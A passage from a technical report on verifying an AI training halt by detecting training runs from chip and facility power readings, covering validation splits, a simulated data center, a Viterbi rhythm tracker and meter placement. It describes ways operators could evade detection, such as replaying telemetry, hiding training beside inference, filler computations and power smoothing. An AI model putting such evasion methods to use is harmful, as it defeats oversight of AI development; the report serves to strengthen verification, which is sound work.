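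All the inference in this collection was prompt processing, using 512-token texts and the same batch sizes as full fine-tuning. This is sensible for an experiment, because inference and training then differ only in the backward pass and the update. But a commercial service spends much of its time generating answers, which the collection doesn't include. A verifier therefore can't use the 97% figure to estimate how many false alarms to expect from an ordinary chatbot service.

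### Forged telemetry and external probes

Telemetry can be inaccurate even when the operator is honest. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested the built-in power sensors of more than 70 NVIDIA chips and checked some of them against an external meter. On the A100 and H100, the sensor samples power only 25% of the time, so it can miss large changes in between. Four repetitions of the same short computation on an A100 produced readings from 80 to 200 watts. The sensors also had an error of about 5% of the reading, whereas NVIDIA's documentation gave 5 watts. On a chip drawing 700 watts, a 5% error is about 35 watts.

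Sensors like these also report slowly, and for years NVIDIA's software returned only averages. *PowerSensor3* (2025) presents an open-source external meter developed in response to such problems. It describes researchers who had to make their test programs run several orders of magnitude longer to collect enough readings from the chip.

The chip's built-in sensor seems good enough for windows of many seconds. Rahman and Tajdari put a smart plug between a desktop computer and the wall and compared its readings with the chip's. During ordinary work, the power at the wall rose by 0.97 watts for every watt that the chip reported. A test bench should include a check like this, because it costs little and would expose a faulty counter.

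Forgery is the more serious problem. If the operator's software replays old readings of real inference while the chip trains, a more accurate classifier will not help, because the readings are genuine. Signed readings alone would not prevent this, so Rahman and Tajdari would also tie each one to a fresh random number from the verifier so that old readings can't be reused. The verifier would also need proof that nobody had replaced the monitoring program.

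*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores what a verifier can still measure when it can trust neither the chip nor its host computer. The method measures timing and memory behavior instead of relying on the vendor's counters, and these measurements still correlate with how hard the chip is working. They could reveal that a supposedly idle chip is busy, but would not establish that it is training.

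An operator cannot fool an external probe by replaying readings, because the probe's signal bypasses the operator's software. But the verifier has to measure every route by which power reaches the chip. Kimpson notes that his probe missed the current the H200 draws through its slot on the circuit board. Such a slot can supply up to 75 watts, according to Yang and colleagues.

### What to keep out of the fitting data

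Windows from one recording resemble each other for many reasons unrelated to training, such as room temperature or driver version. If some windows of a recording are in the fitting data and others are in the test data, the classifier can classify the test windows correctly by recognizing the recording.

Shulman (2026), in *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?*, measured this effect for classifiers that identify drones by their radio signals. In a simulation, he created two classes so similar that no classifier could exceed about 65% accuracy on new recordings. He then gave each recording a random fingerprint that had nothing to do with its class. As the fingerprints became stronger, the measured accuracy of a random forest changed as follows:

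| Strength of the fingerprint | Windows split at random | Whole recordings held out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 62% |
| Moderate | 90% | 57% |
| Strong | 100% | 50% |

The random split made a useless classifier look perfect. Adding more recordings hardly reduced the problem. With a fairly strong fingerprint and 32 recordings per class, the random split still gave 97%, compared with 54% when whole recordings were held out. On real recordings of two types of drone, holding out whole recordings lowered the score from 0.74 to 0.46, about what guessing would achieve.

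The remedy depends on the claim that the test has to support. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for medical and other applied research, makes the point with clinics: a test cannot support a claim about a new center unless it holds out whole centers. For a training detector, the equivalent rules are:

| The tool should work on | Hold out | Published accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| New runs of familiar work | Whole runs | 98.2%, disguised runs included (Rahman and Tajdari) |
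| Unfamiliar jobs | Every run of a job | 97.6%, ordinary work only (Rahman and Tajdari) |
| Unfamiliar models | Every recording of a model | 97% (Gargiulo and Kulp) |
| Unfamiliar chip types | Every recording from a chip type | 99.4 to 100%, ordinary work only (Rahman and Tajdari) |
| Another chip of the same type | Every recording from that chip | Not reported in either study |

The last row is needed because two chips of the same type are not physically identical. Small differences in the distance between components change their electrical resistance and capacitance. Researchers in cryptography know this problem from side-channel attacks, which recover secret keys from a device's power draw or radiation. *Mind the Portability*, a paper from 2020, found that testing such an attack on the device used to develop it can overstate its effectiveness by an order of magnitude. *A Review and Comparison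 of AI Enhanced Side Channel Analysis* (2024) describes a classifier that was trained on only one device and failed on a second. A similar classifier trained on four devices reached 99.9% accuracy on a device not used in training.

Training detectors are probably less sensitive to such differences. An attacker trying to extract a cryptographic key has to measure tiny variations in power, while an optimizer update changes the current for a noticeable fraction of a second. But Gargiulo and Kulp had only one H200, so their data can't show whether this is true. Borrowing three more chips and testing them would be a cheap way to find out.

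Kimpson found that a few minutes of permitted work recorded on one day poorly represented the same work on other days. A tester should therefore spread the recordings of every workload over several days and reserve all the recordings from at least one day for the final test. If all the training recordings come from Monday and all the inference recordings from Tuesday, a classifier that has only learned to tell the days apart will score very well.

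The published tests mostly hold out one thing at a time. Rahman and Tajdari tried new chips with largely familiar programs, and new programs on familiar chips. An inspector arriving at a data center some years into a halt will probably find new programs running on new chips. A tester could imitate this by leaving one chip type, several models and the last week of recordings out of the fitting data, then testing only on recordings of those models on that chip type from that week. Few recordings will meet all three conditions, so the tester has to plan for this before recording anything.

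Choosing the alarm threshold is part of fitting the detector. *Model validation in machine learning* allows a tester to choose it on an inner part of the fitting data and then only to apply it to the test data. Choosing and testing the threshold on the same data can hide false alarms. Gargiulo and Kulp, for example, added a rule to detect disguised training and set its threshold so that it caused no false alarms on their ordinary recordings. As they acknowledge, this guaranteed that the rule would add none when tested on those recordings. When they chose the threshold on one part of the recordings and counted errors on another, the rule did add false alarms.

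The correct answers must also come from outside the tool. The *TRACE artifact*, a set of files from a study of data-center telemetry, contains 20,284 constructed cases. Their expected answers use the same constants as the program under test, so according to the documentation, a high match rate shows only that the program is consistent with itself. The study also recorded telemetry from a real cluster running known jobs on a schedule, which is the better basis for measuring detection.

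### A second team's recordings

The strictest of these splits holds out all of one laboratory's recordings. In November 2026, Kimpson downloaded the recordings that Gargiulo and Kulp had published and rebuilt their two classifiers. He fitted one to their ordinary recordings and the other to both those and their recordings of disguised training. He then tested both classifiers on his own recordings.

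The check should have been fairly easy. Both teams used a Rogowski coil and the same version of the H200, hosted by the same company. The main differences were in the programs, because Kimpson had written his own for a much smaller model. He had also recorded training hidden beside inference, with the two running as separate processes on the same chip. In two of the three runs, one process paused regularly to keep training at a set share of the work. In the third, neither process paused.

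| Work on Kimpson's chip | Windows flagged by the classifier fitted to ordinary recordings | Windows flagged by the classifier also fitted to disguised training |
|---|---|---|
| Open training | 100% | 100% |
| Generating answers (permitted) | 0% | 0% |
| Processing prompts (permitted) | 2.4% | 100% |
| Hidden training with pauses, two runs | 100% | 100% |
| Hidden training without pauses, one run | 0% | 100% |

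One classifier missed a hidden training run completely. The other caught it but treated all prompt processing as training, so it would raise constant false alarms at a data center that mostly processes long documents. Kimpson points out that a verifier could not have known from fitting the classifiers which result to expect. More encouragingly, both classifiers recognized all the open training, and neither flagged any answer generation, even though the data they had learned from contained no examples of it.

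The second classifier's average false-alarm rate depended on the mix of inference in the test. Kimpson required a classifier to flag no more than 20% of permitted inference, and this one passed with 16.7% only because five of his six inference recordings were of answer generation. With equal amounts of both kinds of inference, it would have flagged 50%. A test report should therefore list the false-alarm rate for each kind of permitted work separately, and a verifier should compare the list with what the data center runs.

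Part of the problem may be that Kimpson's recorder took fewer readings per second and lacked a filter that the first team had applied to its data. When he tested his version on the first team's recordings, it reached 90.8%, well short of 97%. But he also made 300 new recordings to the first team's design, using his own chip and probe, and fitted another classifier to them. It flagged all the prompt processing too, and caught only 0.6% of the windows in the hidden run without pauses. Differences between chips or probes cannot explain that failure. More likely, the two teams' programs load the chip differently, even when both teams would call the work "inference".

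This check involved one recording of prompt processing and one hidden run that caused trouble, so it cannot be used to estimate how often classifiers fail in a new laboratory. It shows that a sound split between training and test data within one collection is not enough to validate a classifier. Gargiulo and Kulp correctly held out whole models, but the same people had written all the programs, and each model ran them in much the same way. Their 97% is a fair estimate for similar recordings. A verifier should treat any figure from a single laboratory as provisional until another team has tested the finished classifier, with its threshold already fixed, on that team's own programs.

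Such tests would be easier with more public recordings. The *Dataset of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, from the US energy laboratory NLR, contains labeled power measurements of language and image models during training and inference on different numbers of servers in the laboratory's supercomputer Kestrel. *Open telemetry as a first metrological layer* proposes that public clusters around the world contribute measurements of known work, including the training of their own models. Operators could forge the counters this proposal relies on, but that matters little for a shared test collection, because contributors have no reason to hide anything. During a halt, clusters could add measurements of only small training runs, so those that could contribute measurements of larger runs should do so beforehand.

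### What one server leaves open

Some gaps in the evidence come from the choice of programs, and more tests on single chips could fill them. The most important gap concerns the optimizer update. Gargiulo and Kulp made sure that every training recording contained at least one complete update. For three of their models, they had to reduce the number of batches between updates to fit a full cycle into five seconds. A real operator has no reason to do this. If a run updates its weights once a minute and the update takes a fifth of a second, only about 8% of five-second windows contain a whole update, and the 97% figure doesn't cover the rest. Kimpson's experiment doesn't fill this gap, because his detection rates exclude windows with only part of a training step. A tester could fill it on one chip by accumulating gradients for several minutes between updates and scoring every window, with or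 without an update.

Another gap is that both studies used only NVIDIA hardware. Rahman and Tajdari name AMD, Huawei, Google and Amazon as makers of chips that they did not test. A classifier that takes NVIDIA's nine counters as input cannot be used unchanged on a chip with different ones. Even power readings need fresh checks, because another maker's sensor may average power differently or cover different components. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) describes itself as among the first studies to examine AMD's sensors on and off the chip together. An agreement that covers these other makers' chips would need a separate set of recordings for each make.

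Other questions can't be answered with a single server. Within a server, NVIDIA chips exchange gradients over very fast direct links. Between servers, the data usually travels over a different network, and Rahman and Tajdari expect both the signs of training and the ways to hide them to differ there. They could not train a model with more than 70 billion weights, while frontier models are often much larger and need more than eight chips just to run.

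The sensor would probably be different as well. Kimpson and colleagues expect a realistic agreement to use meters on racks or on a whole building's power supply, taking about ten readings a second, a million times fewer than the probe on the H200. Such a meter would miss the short dip of an optimizer update, so detection would have to rely on the iteration cadence of many chips working in step. That cadence also drifts in a way a single chip cannot reproduce, because every step waits for the slowest chip in the run. An overheating chip or a congested network link can slow the whole run for seconds to hours. Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real facility of this kind, so they simulated one.

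## Predicting how a large cluster will look to the tool

A test on one chip poorly predicts what a whole building's meter will record, because a chip training alone doesn't pause to exchange gradients. Kimpson and colleagues trained a model on one NVIDIA A100, which drew about 370 watts. Its power varied by only a few watts with each training iteration, about 0.4% of the board's power. For a large run, they assume that power falls by about 30% whenever the chips exchange gradients, a change 75 times as large. Real drops can be larger, such as the 80% that Jensen and colleagues give for an H100.

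A verifier who tried a building meter's software on a single chip might therefore wrongly reject it. The opposite mistake is to expect that a sign found with a fast probe on one chip will survive in the total of thousands. Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, describe a Meta data center with 83,000 NVIDIA GB200 chips, where power peaks on different chips are milliseconds apart even when all the chips train in step. If the timing varies from chip to chip with a standard deviation of s seconds, adding up many chips multiplies a signal of frequency f by about

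e^(−(2πfs)²/2).

With s = 3 milliseconds, a rhythm of one cycle a second loses about 0.02% of its strength, but a feature at 100 cycles a second loses 83%. The short dips that the current probe relied on would mostly disappear, while the rhythm of the iterations would remain.

### How the power of many chips adds up

Suppose the power draw of each of N chips swings by a watts. If all the chips rise and fall together, the total swing is N × a. If they vary independently, most of the variation cancels because some chips rise while others fall. The variances of independent signals add, so the total variance is N × a² and the typical swing is √N × a.

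Going from 8 chips to 8,000 therefore makes a synchronized swing 1,000 times as large, but an unsynchronized one only about 32 times as large. Total power also grows 1,000 times, so if both swings were 10% of the load on 8 chips, the synchronized one would still be 10% on 8,000 chips and the unsynchronized one would be about 0.3%. This difference is the main reason to expect a large training run to be easier to detect than a small one. Inference servers answer different requests at different moments, so their fluctuations should largely cancel.

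The same rule limits some nuisance signals. Kimpson and colleagues measured a second rhythm in their A100, at 0.31 to 0.45 hertz, which came from the card's power management and appeared whenever its load varied. They expect this rhythm to grow only with √N, because each card's controller runs independently.

Small correlations can upset the calculation, however. If every pair of chips has the correlation c, the total swing is

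a × √(N + N(N − 1)c).

For 8,000 chips with c = 0.01, this is about 805 × a, nine times the value for independent chips. Assuming that inference servers are "nearly" independent may therefore be badly wrong at the scale of a data center. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), a public collection of power recordings, measures synchronization by dividing how sharply a server's total power changes by the sum of the changes on its separate chips. The result is 1 if all chips change together, and should be about 1/√N if they are independent, or 0.5 for a server with four chips.

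Measurements of training on several servers fit the rule so far. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) reports that the swings grow in proportion to the number of chips in the job. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning a language model with 70 billion weights on 8 to 64 H100s and training an image model on 4 to 64. In both cases, the standard deviation of total power grew linearly with the number of servers. But this figure covers whole sessions, including the start-up and the pauses in which the software evaluates the model. With 64 chips, the image model's power ranged from about 12 to 48 kilowatts, largely because of those evaluations. The result therefore shows that the chips speed up and slow down together over minutes, but not how the one-second swings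 grow. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) gives more direct evidence from eight servers that trained a 70-billion-weight model together. Their power followed a square wave, with regular drops on all eight.

### A simulated data center

In October 2026, Kimpson and colleagues published the most complete attempt to predict what a meter on a large facility would record. They built a mathematical model of the facility's power use and tested a detector on the recordings the model generated.

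They took the training part from Ko and Zhu, two power engineers who studied the effect of AI on the grid in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*. Step i of a run lasts

T_i = 1 / (f × (1 + ξ_i))

seconds. The cadence f lies between 0.5 and 1.5 hertz and is fixed for each run, while ξ_i is a random number with a standard deviation of 0.1, drawn afresh for every step. Computing takes up most of the step. Power then drops by 30% on average, with small random differences between steps.

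These random differences cancel over many steps, so the average cadence in the Ko and Zhu model never moves. But one slow chip can delay a real run for hours, so Kimpson and colleagues multiplied f by a drifting factor g:

g_i − 1 = 0.98 × (g_(i−1) − 1) + a small random change.

The factor of 0.98 slowly pulls the cadence back to its starting value, so a disturbance takes about 50 steps to fade. The tested drift strengths ranged from zero to a standard deviation of 1.5 hertz.

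Ko and Zhu had left out inference, which they expected to use little power and to run on separate equipment. Kimpson and colleagues had to design their own inference model, with four components:

- A constant load equal to half the peak power.
- Random variation from writing answers, spread over all frequencies between 0.1 and 4 hertz, with a typical size of 40% of peak power.
- A slow change in the strength of that variation over about five seconds. It represents models that send each token to only a few of their parts, which makes some batches more work than others.
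- Pulses of a tenth of a second for reading prompts, which arrive at random about every 12.5 seconds.

The model deliberately exaggerates the fluctuations from inference by treating the entire inference load as one serving system. In a real data center, the fluctuations from many independent copies of an AI model would partly cancel out.

In the simulated data center, one dominant job accounts for 90% of the peak AI power. Four small training jobs and four small fine-tuning jobs share the rest. The dominant job is training in the recordings that should trigger an alarm and inference in the others, while the eight small jobs run in both. The tool must therefore detect a large training run among small ones, as it would need to under a halt that permits small runs.

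### Following a rhythm that drifts

In the simulation, the obvious detector, which looks for a strong peak at one frequency, caught 98% of runs with a steady cadence, but only 59% when the cadence drifted by 0.1 hertz and 23% when it drifted by 0.4 hertz. Drift spreads the peak over many frequencies, so no single frequency stands out.

Kimpson and colleagues instead used a Viterbi tracker, a method that engineers developed for following the sound of vessels in sonar recordings and that physicists later used to search for gravitational waves. It works as follows:

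1. The program subtracts the average power from a five-minute recording and cuts the rest into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
2. For each frame it computes how much of the variation lies at each frequency. Between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz there are 23 frequency bins, each a sixteenth of a hertz wide.
3. It gives bin k in frame j the value L(k, j), the natural logarithm of the power in that bin divided by the median power of all 23 bins. A bin ten times as strong as the median gets a value of 2.3.
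4. It searches for the best path through the frames, choosing one bin per frame. A path collects the values of its bins and pays a penalty of 1 for every bin that it moves up or down between frames.

The score of the recording is that of its best path, averaged over the n frames:

V = (1/n) × max [ Σ L(k_j, j) − Σ |k_j − k_(j−1)| ].

A drifting training run leaves a bright line that bends slowly across the frames. Following it to the next bin subtracts 1 from the path's score but adds 2.3 if the line is ten times as strong as the median, so the path follows the line. Random noise also produces bright bins, but they are scattered, and a path that jumps between them loses more than it gains. The program finds the best of the 23^36 possible paths without trying them all, because at each frame it needs to keep only the best path into each bin.

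Even noise produces a positive score, because the program always picks the most favorable path. In one example, inference scored 0.73. Kimpson and colleagues set the alarm threshold at about 0.91, where 1% of the recordings without a dominant training run would cause a false alarm.

At this setting, the tracker caught every run with a drift of up to 0.4 hertz, 99% of runs at 0.8 hertz and 96% at 1.5 hertz. A benchmark test that used the exact average spectra of both kinds of recording caught every run, so the simpler tracker's detection rate was at most four percentage points lower. Deliberate disguises also mostly failed, with one important exception.

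The false-alarm rate is less certain than the detection rate. Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold for these tests with 200 recordings of permitted work, and allowed two of them to exceed it. With so few recordings, the true rate at that threshold could be as high as 3%. Simulating more recordings would be an easy way to reduce this uncertainty, but it would not show whether the simulated inference resembles real inference.

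### What the meter must record

A meter can lose the iteration cadence by taking readings too rarely or by averaging each reading over too long a time. The simulation gives fairly clear limits:

| Readings per second | Averaging time | Training runs detected |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 20 | None | Nearly all |
| 20 | 0.5 seconds | 94% |
| 20 | 1 second | 32% |
| 1 | None | 33% |

Averaging over τ seconds multiplies the swing of a rhythm of frequency f by |sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|. For one cycle a second and τ = 0.5, about 64% of the swing remains. With τ = 1, the swing vanishes because each reading covers one full cycle.

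At the limit of two readings a second, a meter can correctly record only rhythms up to one hertz. Faster rhythms appear at a false frequency. A run at 1.2 hertz, for example, would appear at 0.8 hertz, where the tracker would still find it. Many meters prevent this effect with a filter that removes fast variation, but the filter would also remove the evidence of such a run. A meter with this kind of filter needs about 3.4 readings a second, twice the highest frequency in the tracker's range. Ten readings a second, each averaged over a tenth of a second, would leave a comfortable margin.

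The power readings that data centers already keep can fall well short of this. In Meta's racks, the built-in power supplies average their readings over one second, and Meta's software logs the result only every few seconds. According to Ardestani and colleagues, these readings also systematically overstate power. A verifier therefore needs its own meters, and should check the meters' actual averaging time on a test bench with a load that switches on and off once a second.

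The verifier must also decide how many chips each meter should cover. Meta's layout gives a sense of the options. The chip counts for panels, switchboards and halls are estimates from the figures that Ardestani and colleagues give:

| Place of the meter | Chips behind each meter | Meters for the site |
|---|---|---|
| Rack | 36 | 2,300 |
| Power panel | About 120 | 700 |
| Main switchboard | About 1,400 | 60 |
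| Data hall | About 4,150 | 20 |

Sixty meters at the switchboards are much easier to install and guard than 2,300 in the racks, but a hidden run may be a small part of the load behind a large meter. For example, 1,000 chips might train in secret while 99,000 others do inference in servers of eight, with each server's power fluctuating as strongly as in the simulation. If the servers fluctuate independently, the training rhythm at a meter for the whole site would be roughly twice as strong as the inference noise at the same frequency, and the tracker would have a fair chance of detecting it. If the correlation between servers were only 0.01, the rhythm would be about a fifth as strong as the noise and probably undetectable.

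Whether a few large meters are enough thus depends on the correlation between inference servers. The simulation has only one serving system, so it can't be used to estimate this correlation, but a verifier can measure it in real data centers even during a halt. If the correlation is too high, the verifier has to install more meters, each covering fewer chips.

### How far to trust the simulation

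Every recording in the test of the tracker came from a computer program. Companies treat power measurements of their facilities as trade secrets, and Kimpson and colleagues did not have the equipment to run training on many chips and measure it with an external meter. They plan to do this in a future study.

Their simulation also contains no individual chips. Ko and Zhu treat a data center as a scaled-up GPU with some added randomness, and Kimpson and colleagues gave their simulated data center the power of a single accelerator board, 850 watts at its peak plus 250 watts of overhead. The scale doesn't affect the detector, which uses relative strength. But this approach assumes that the power draw of thousands of chips rises and falls together, so the simulation cannot show whether it does.

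The training part has some support from measurements. Ko and Zhu based its cadence, phase lengths and power drop on published studies. They compared the resulting curves with public recordings, and researchers at Amazon and Meta told them the behavior matched their experience. Nobody outside those companies could check the numbers against a real facility.

The inference part of the simulation has the weakest support. Its form follows what is known about serving software, but Kimpson and colleagues chose the strengths themselves and did not compare the result with measurements. Since the tracker must ignore inference, an error here mostly affects the false-alarm rate. Real inference could be quieter than simulated, which would help the verifier, or it could contain a rhythm, which would cause false alarms.

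*From Servers to Sites* (Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal, 2026) describes a better model of inference power, fitted to measurements of seven language models on A100 and H100 servers. It uses the arriving requests to calculate how many a server is handling at each moment, converts that number into one of about ten power levels, and adds up the power of all the servers at a site. The median error in total energy was below 5% for most setups. The model produces four values a second, just enough to cover the tracker's range. For most of the language models, it draws power at random within each level, because Wilkins and colleagues found little connection between successive readings. That finding is mildly encouraging for a tool that relies on inference having no rhythm. But random draws could not reproduce a weak rhythm if real servers had one, so a verifier should use real recordings to set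 the alarm threshold.

Another weak point is the tracker's range of cadences, because it searches only for training steps that last between 0.6 and 3.3 seconds. Choukse and colleagues found that the power swings of a large production job were at 0.2 to 3 hertz, and that power drops can be as rare as one every tens of seconds, depending on the size of the job. An honest operator's run could easily fall outside the tracker's range. The tracker might still catch it, because a square wave that repeats every five seconds also contains weaker rhythms at multiples of its frequency. For steps of ten seconds, a verifier would do better to use frames of about 48 seconds instead of 16. A five-minute recording would then have only 11 frames, so the tracker would need longer recordings to collect the same evidence. Reinforcement learning with steps of several minutes would need a different method.

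The easiest next test would be to run the finished tracker on existing measurements. Vercellino and colleagues' public recordings from NLR's supercomputer have ten readings a second and cover fine-tuning on up to 64 chips and inference on a single server. The readings come from the chips' own sensors, so they cannot show what an external meter would record, but they could quickly expose a mistake in the model.

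### A ladder of real tests

A verifier can check whether predictions based on small clusters hold for larger ones by testing at several sizes, for example with 8, 64, 512 and 4,096 chips. The verifier writes down a prediction for each size before anyone takes the measurement, because a predictive model with enough adjustable parameters can be made to fit almost any result afterward.

Suppose that training on 8 H100s, each drawing 700 watts, causes a swing of 30%, or 1.7 kilowatts, and that inference on the same server fluctuates by 1 kilowatt. The simple scaling rules then predict:

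| Chips | Training swing | Inference fluctuation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.7 kW | 1 kW | 1.7 |
| 64 | 13 kW | 2.8 kW | 4.8 |
| 512 | 108 kW | 8 kW | 13 |
| 4,096 | 860 kW | 23 kW | 38 |

For the real prediction, the verifier should estimate how long the chips will take to exchange gradients at each cluster size, and predict the depth of the drop from that. Chips in one server exchange gradients over very fast links, so they may hardly pause, and the swing could grow more than eightfold when the run first spreads to several servers. In the fine-tuning runs of Vercellino and colleagues, the fluctuations became more pronounced as the number of servers grew.

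A test at one size could go like this:

1. The test team fixes the tracker's program and its alarm threshold.
2. It predicts the cadence, the training swing, the inference fluctuation and the share of runs that the tracker will catch. Each prediction has a range, such as 90 to 130 kilowatts for the swing on 512 chips.
3. It gives the predictions to someone outside the team, who keeps them until the test is over.
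4. Operators run several kinds of training and inference while meters at the racks, the panels and the switchboard record at the same time. The chips' own sensors record too.
5. The team compares the results with the predictions, and uses them to improve the prediction for the next size.

A five-minute run on 4,096 chips is far below the size at which the MIRI draft requires approval, so a verifier could do all of this during a halt. The runs should differ in how they divide the model among the chips, because the division affects how long the chips communicate and whether they all do so at once.

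The growth of the swing between two cluster sizes shows how well the chips are synchronized. From one size to the next, the swing grows by a factor of 8 if the chips are perfectly synchronized and 2.8 if they are unsynchronized. If the team measures a factor of 6, some synchronization is being lost. The loss is small in a single step, but after three steps the swing would have grown by a factor of 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 instead of 512, leaving it at 42% of the predicted value.

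A failed prediction has different possible causes depending on which number was wrong. If the swing is too small at every meter, the chips may be communicating while they compute instead of pausing to do so. If the swing is right at the racks but too small at the switchboard, the racks are out of sync or equipment between the racks and the switchboard is smoothing the load. If the swing is right everywhere but the tracker misses the run, the cadence is probably outside the search range or the noise is stronger than expected. A larger swing than predicted makes the run easier to detect, but it still shows that the model is wrong and may predict too large a swing at the next cluster size.

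In all these cases, the verifier should not claim that the tool works on larger clusters until the team has found the cause, made a new prediction and confirmed it with new runs. The runs that exposed the mistake cannot be used to confirm the correction, because the team could then adjust the model after every failure and report success each time.

Four correct predictions would be good evidence that the scaling rule holds for clusters somewhat larger than 4,096 chips. A run on 100,000 chips is 24 times as large, about one and a half more steps on the ladder. The rule would probably still hold, but the run might use different network equipment, longer training steps or more power smoothing, none of which the smaller tests would have covered.

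### Power smoothing and where to put the meter

Grid operators want data centers to get rid of the very signal that the verifier needs. Companies do so in several ways, and these have different consequences for the meter:

| Smoothing method | Where the load becomes level | Can a meter get behind it? |
|---|---|---|
| Filler computations during pauses | In the chip | No |
| Minimum power setting on the chip | In the chip | No |
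| Batteries or capacitors in the rack | Inside the rack | Yes, if it is inside the rack too |
| Storage for a row or a building | Outside the racks | Yes, at the racks |

Storage is the easier problem. Storage that acts as a filter with a ten-second time constant would reduce a one-hertz swing about 63-fold, from 30% of the load to 0.5%. The rack system designed by Jensen and colleagues is meant to smooth the load by about this much. Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing the meter, or a second one, between the storage and the chips. The verifier could also meter the storage, since a battery that levels out the load has to charge and discharge with every training step. However, Choukse and colleagues consider the rack the best place for storage, partly because this protects all the equipment upstream. The verifier would then have to install meters inside the racks, and would need thousands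 of them instead of dozens.

Moving the meter does not help against filler computations, because the chip actually draws the extra power. Meta's program keeps a stream of pointless calculations ready on each chip and backs off when the training job needs the hardware. It can draw nearly 800 watts per chip and slows training by less than 3%. Ardestani and colleagues report that it "completely mitigated" the pulses on a very large training cluster. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes a similar program that the company uses on real training jobs.

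The GB200's minimum power setting smooths power use less thoroughly. Choukse and colleagues explain that it can be set no higher than 90% of rated power, which still leaves some variation, and in their simulation it raised energy use by 10.5%. Detection may still work with partial smoothing of this kind. When Kimpson and colleagues simulated equipment that removed half of the swing around the cadence, detection barely declined. Detection fell to between 45 and 63% when the equipment removed at least 90% of the swing near the middle of the range.

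They also simulated filler work during the pauses, and the tracker still detected every run. But the simulated power still varied a little from one training step to the next, and Meta's program may leave less variation. The disagreement between the simulation and Meta's measurement is a good reason to include runs with smoothing at every size on the ladder.

A halt could also remove most of the reason for smoothing, because large training runs cause the power swings that worry grid operators. Data centers that only do inference should have much less need for smoothing equipment. An agreement could require data center operators to declare all smoothing, switch off filler programs on inference clusters, and let inspectors bypass storage for a few hours at times the operators cannot predict. Without such a rule, failing to find a rhythm in a smoothed data center's power use would be almost no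 evidence that nobody is training there.

### Permitted work with a regular rhythm

The tracker detects a regular rhythm in the power draw, whatever causes it. According to Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026), inference does not produce electrical patterns like those of training. This is probably true of ordinary chatbot traffic, but some permitted work is more regular. Kimpson and colleagues give as examples servers under a steady load that only read prompts, and large batches of inference jobs that repeat the same computation and data transfer.

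They simulated five loads that train no model. The first was a program unrelated to AI that repeated a cycle similar to a training step. The second was inference with requests that arrived in regular bursts, 0.9 times a second, and the third was the rhythm of a power controller. The fourth computed gradients without using them, and the fifth carried out complete training steps and then discarded the new weights. Three classifiers, each using several features of the recording, labeled all five as training at least 97% of the time. Better classifiers would not solve this, because no program can distinguish two jobs with identical power curves using only the power curve.

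Before the tool is used, a verifier should therefore run it on every kind of periodic work the data center normally does. Gravitational-wave researchers list the frequencies their instruments produce and ignore signals at those frequencies. A verifier could make a similar list for each facility, but if the tool ignored the listed frequencies, an operator who knew the list could train at one of them to avoid detection. It would be safer to keep detection on at those frequencies and use the list to explain alarms after checking them.

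When a building meter raises an alarm, inspectors should look more closely at the chips it measures. They could clamp fast current probes on a few of them and look for optimizer updates. A few dozen large meters would then cover the whole site, and the verifier would need the expensive probes only where a meter had raised an alarm.

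## Using records of training runs made before the halt

Until a halt begins, AI companies make full-size training runs for their own purposes, and a power meter can record them cheaply. These recordings would come from thousands of chips working on a real run for weeks, so they would help most where the simulation and the small test clusters are weakest. A large enough archive could also contain the 59 independent runs that a verifier needs to support a detection rate of 95%, so the verifier would not need an exemption from the ban to get them.

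Very few suitable recordings of training runs are public, and data centers normally log measurements too infrequently to show the timing of training iterations, so someone would have to build an archive of suitable recordings before the halt.

### What companies and laboratories have published

The clearest public record of a very large run is a power curve in the paper by Choukse and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA. It comes from a production training job on H100 servers and has the regular swings that the simulation assumes. But as Vercellino and colleagues point out, the curve covers only a few minutes and has a relative scale, so it doesn't show how many megawatts the swings reached.

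*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training a model with 405 billion weights on 16,000 chips, mentions power swings of tens of megawatts but describes them only in words. It has more useful data on failures, reporting 466 interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Of the 419 unexpected interruptions, about 78% had confirmed or suspected hardware causes. Training speed also varied by 1 to 2% with the time of day because midday heat affected the chips' clock speeds. A recording of a real run would contain these restarts and slow changes, which a five-minute test would miss.

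Microsoft researchers measured the power used by training and inference in a cloud data center, from single chips up to racks or rows, in the study that introduced the power-management system POLCA. According to Vercellino and colleagues, training's peak power came within about 3% of the limit because the chips peaked together, while inference stayed about 21% below it despite high peaks on single servers. This supports the assumption that fluctuations in inference servers' power partly cancel out. But these figures describe peaks, and a verifier also needs to know how strongly the servers' power is correlated from one second to the next.

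Two laboratories have published data from whole clusters. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) covers six months of 2023 at Acme, a data center of Shanghai AI Laboratory with 4,704 A100s. The laboratory developed models with 7 billion to over 123 billion weights there, and the job logs distinguish pretraining from fine-tuning and evaluation. But Acme's monitoring system took readings only every 15 seconds. Acme also served no users, so the only inference came from jobs such as evaluation. In one evaluation job, the chips did inference only about half the time. The rest of the time went to loading the model, preparing data and testing the programs that the model had written.

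Samsi, Weiss and colleagues (2021), in *The MIT Supercloud Dataset*, recorded the power draw of each chip in use ten times a second on a university cluster with 448 V100s. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, ran and labeled 3,430 jobs on this cluster. A random forest given one minute of readings was up to 93% accurate at identifying which of 26 neural networks a job was training. It was less accurate on the first minute of a job, when many programs are still loading data. The labels are of limited use for a halt because every labeled job is a training job, and only about a tenth trained language models. The collection contains over 17,000 recordings from single chips, often several from one job, so users should keep all the recordings of a job on the same side of the split between training and test data.

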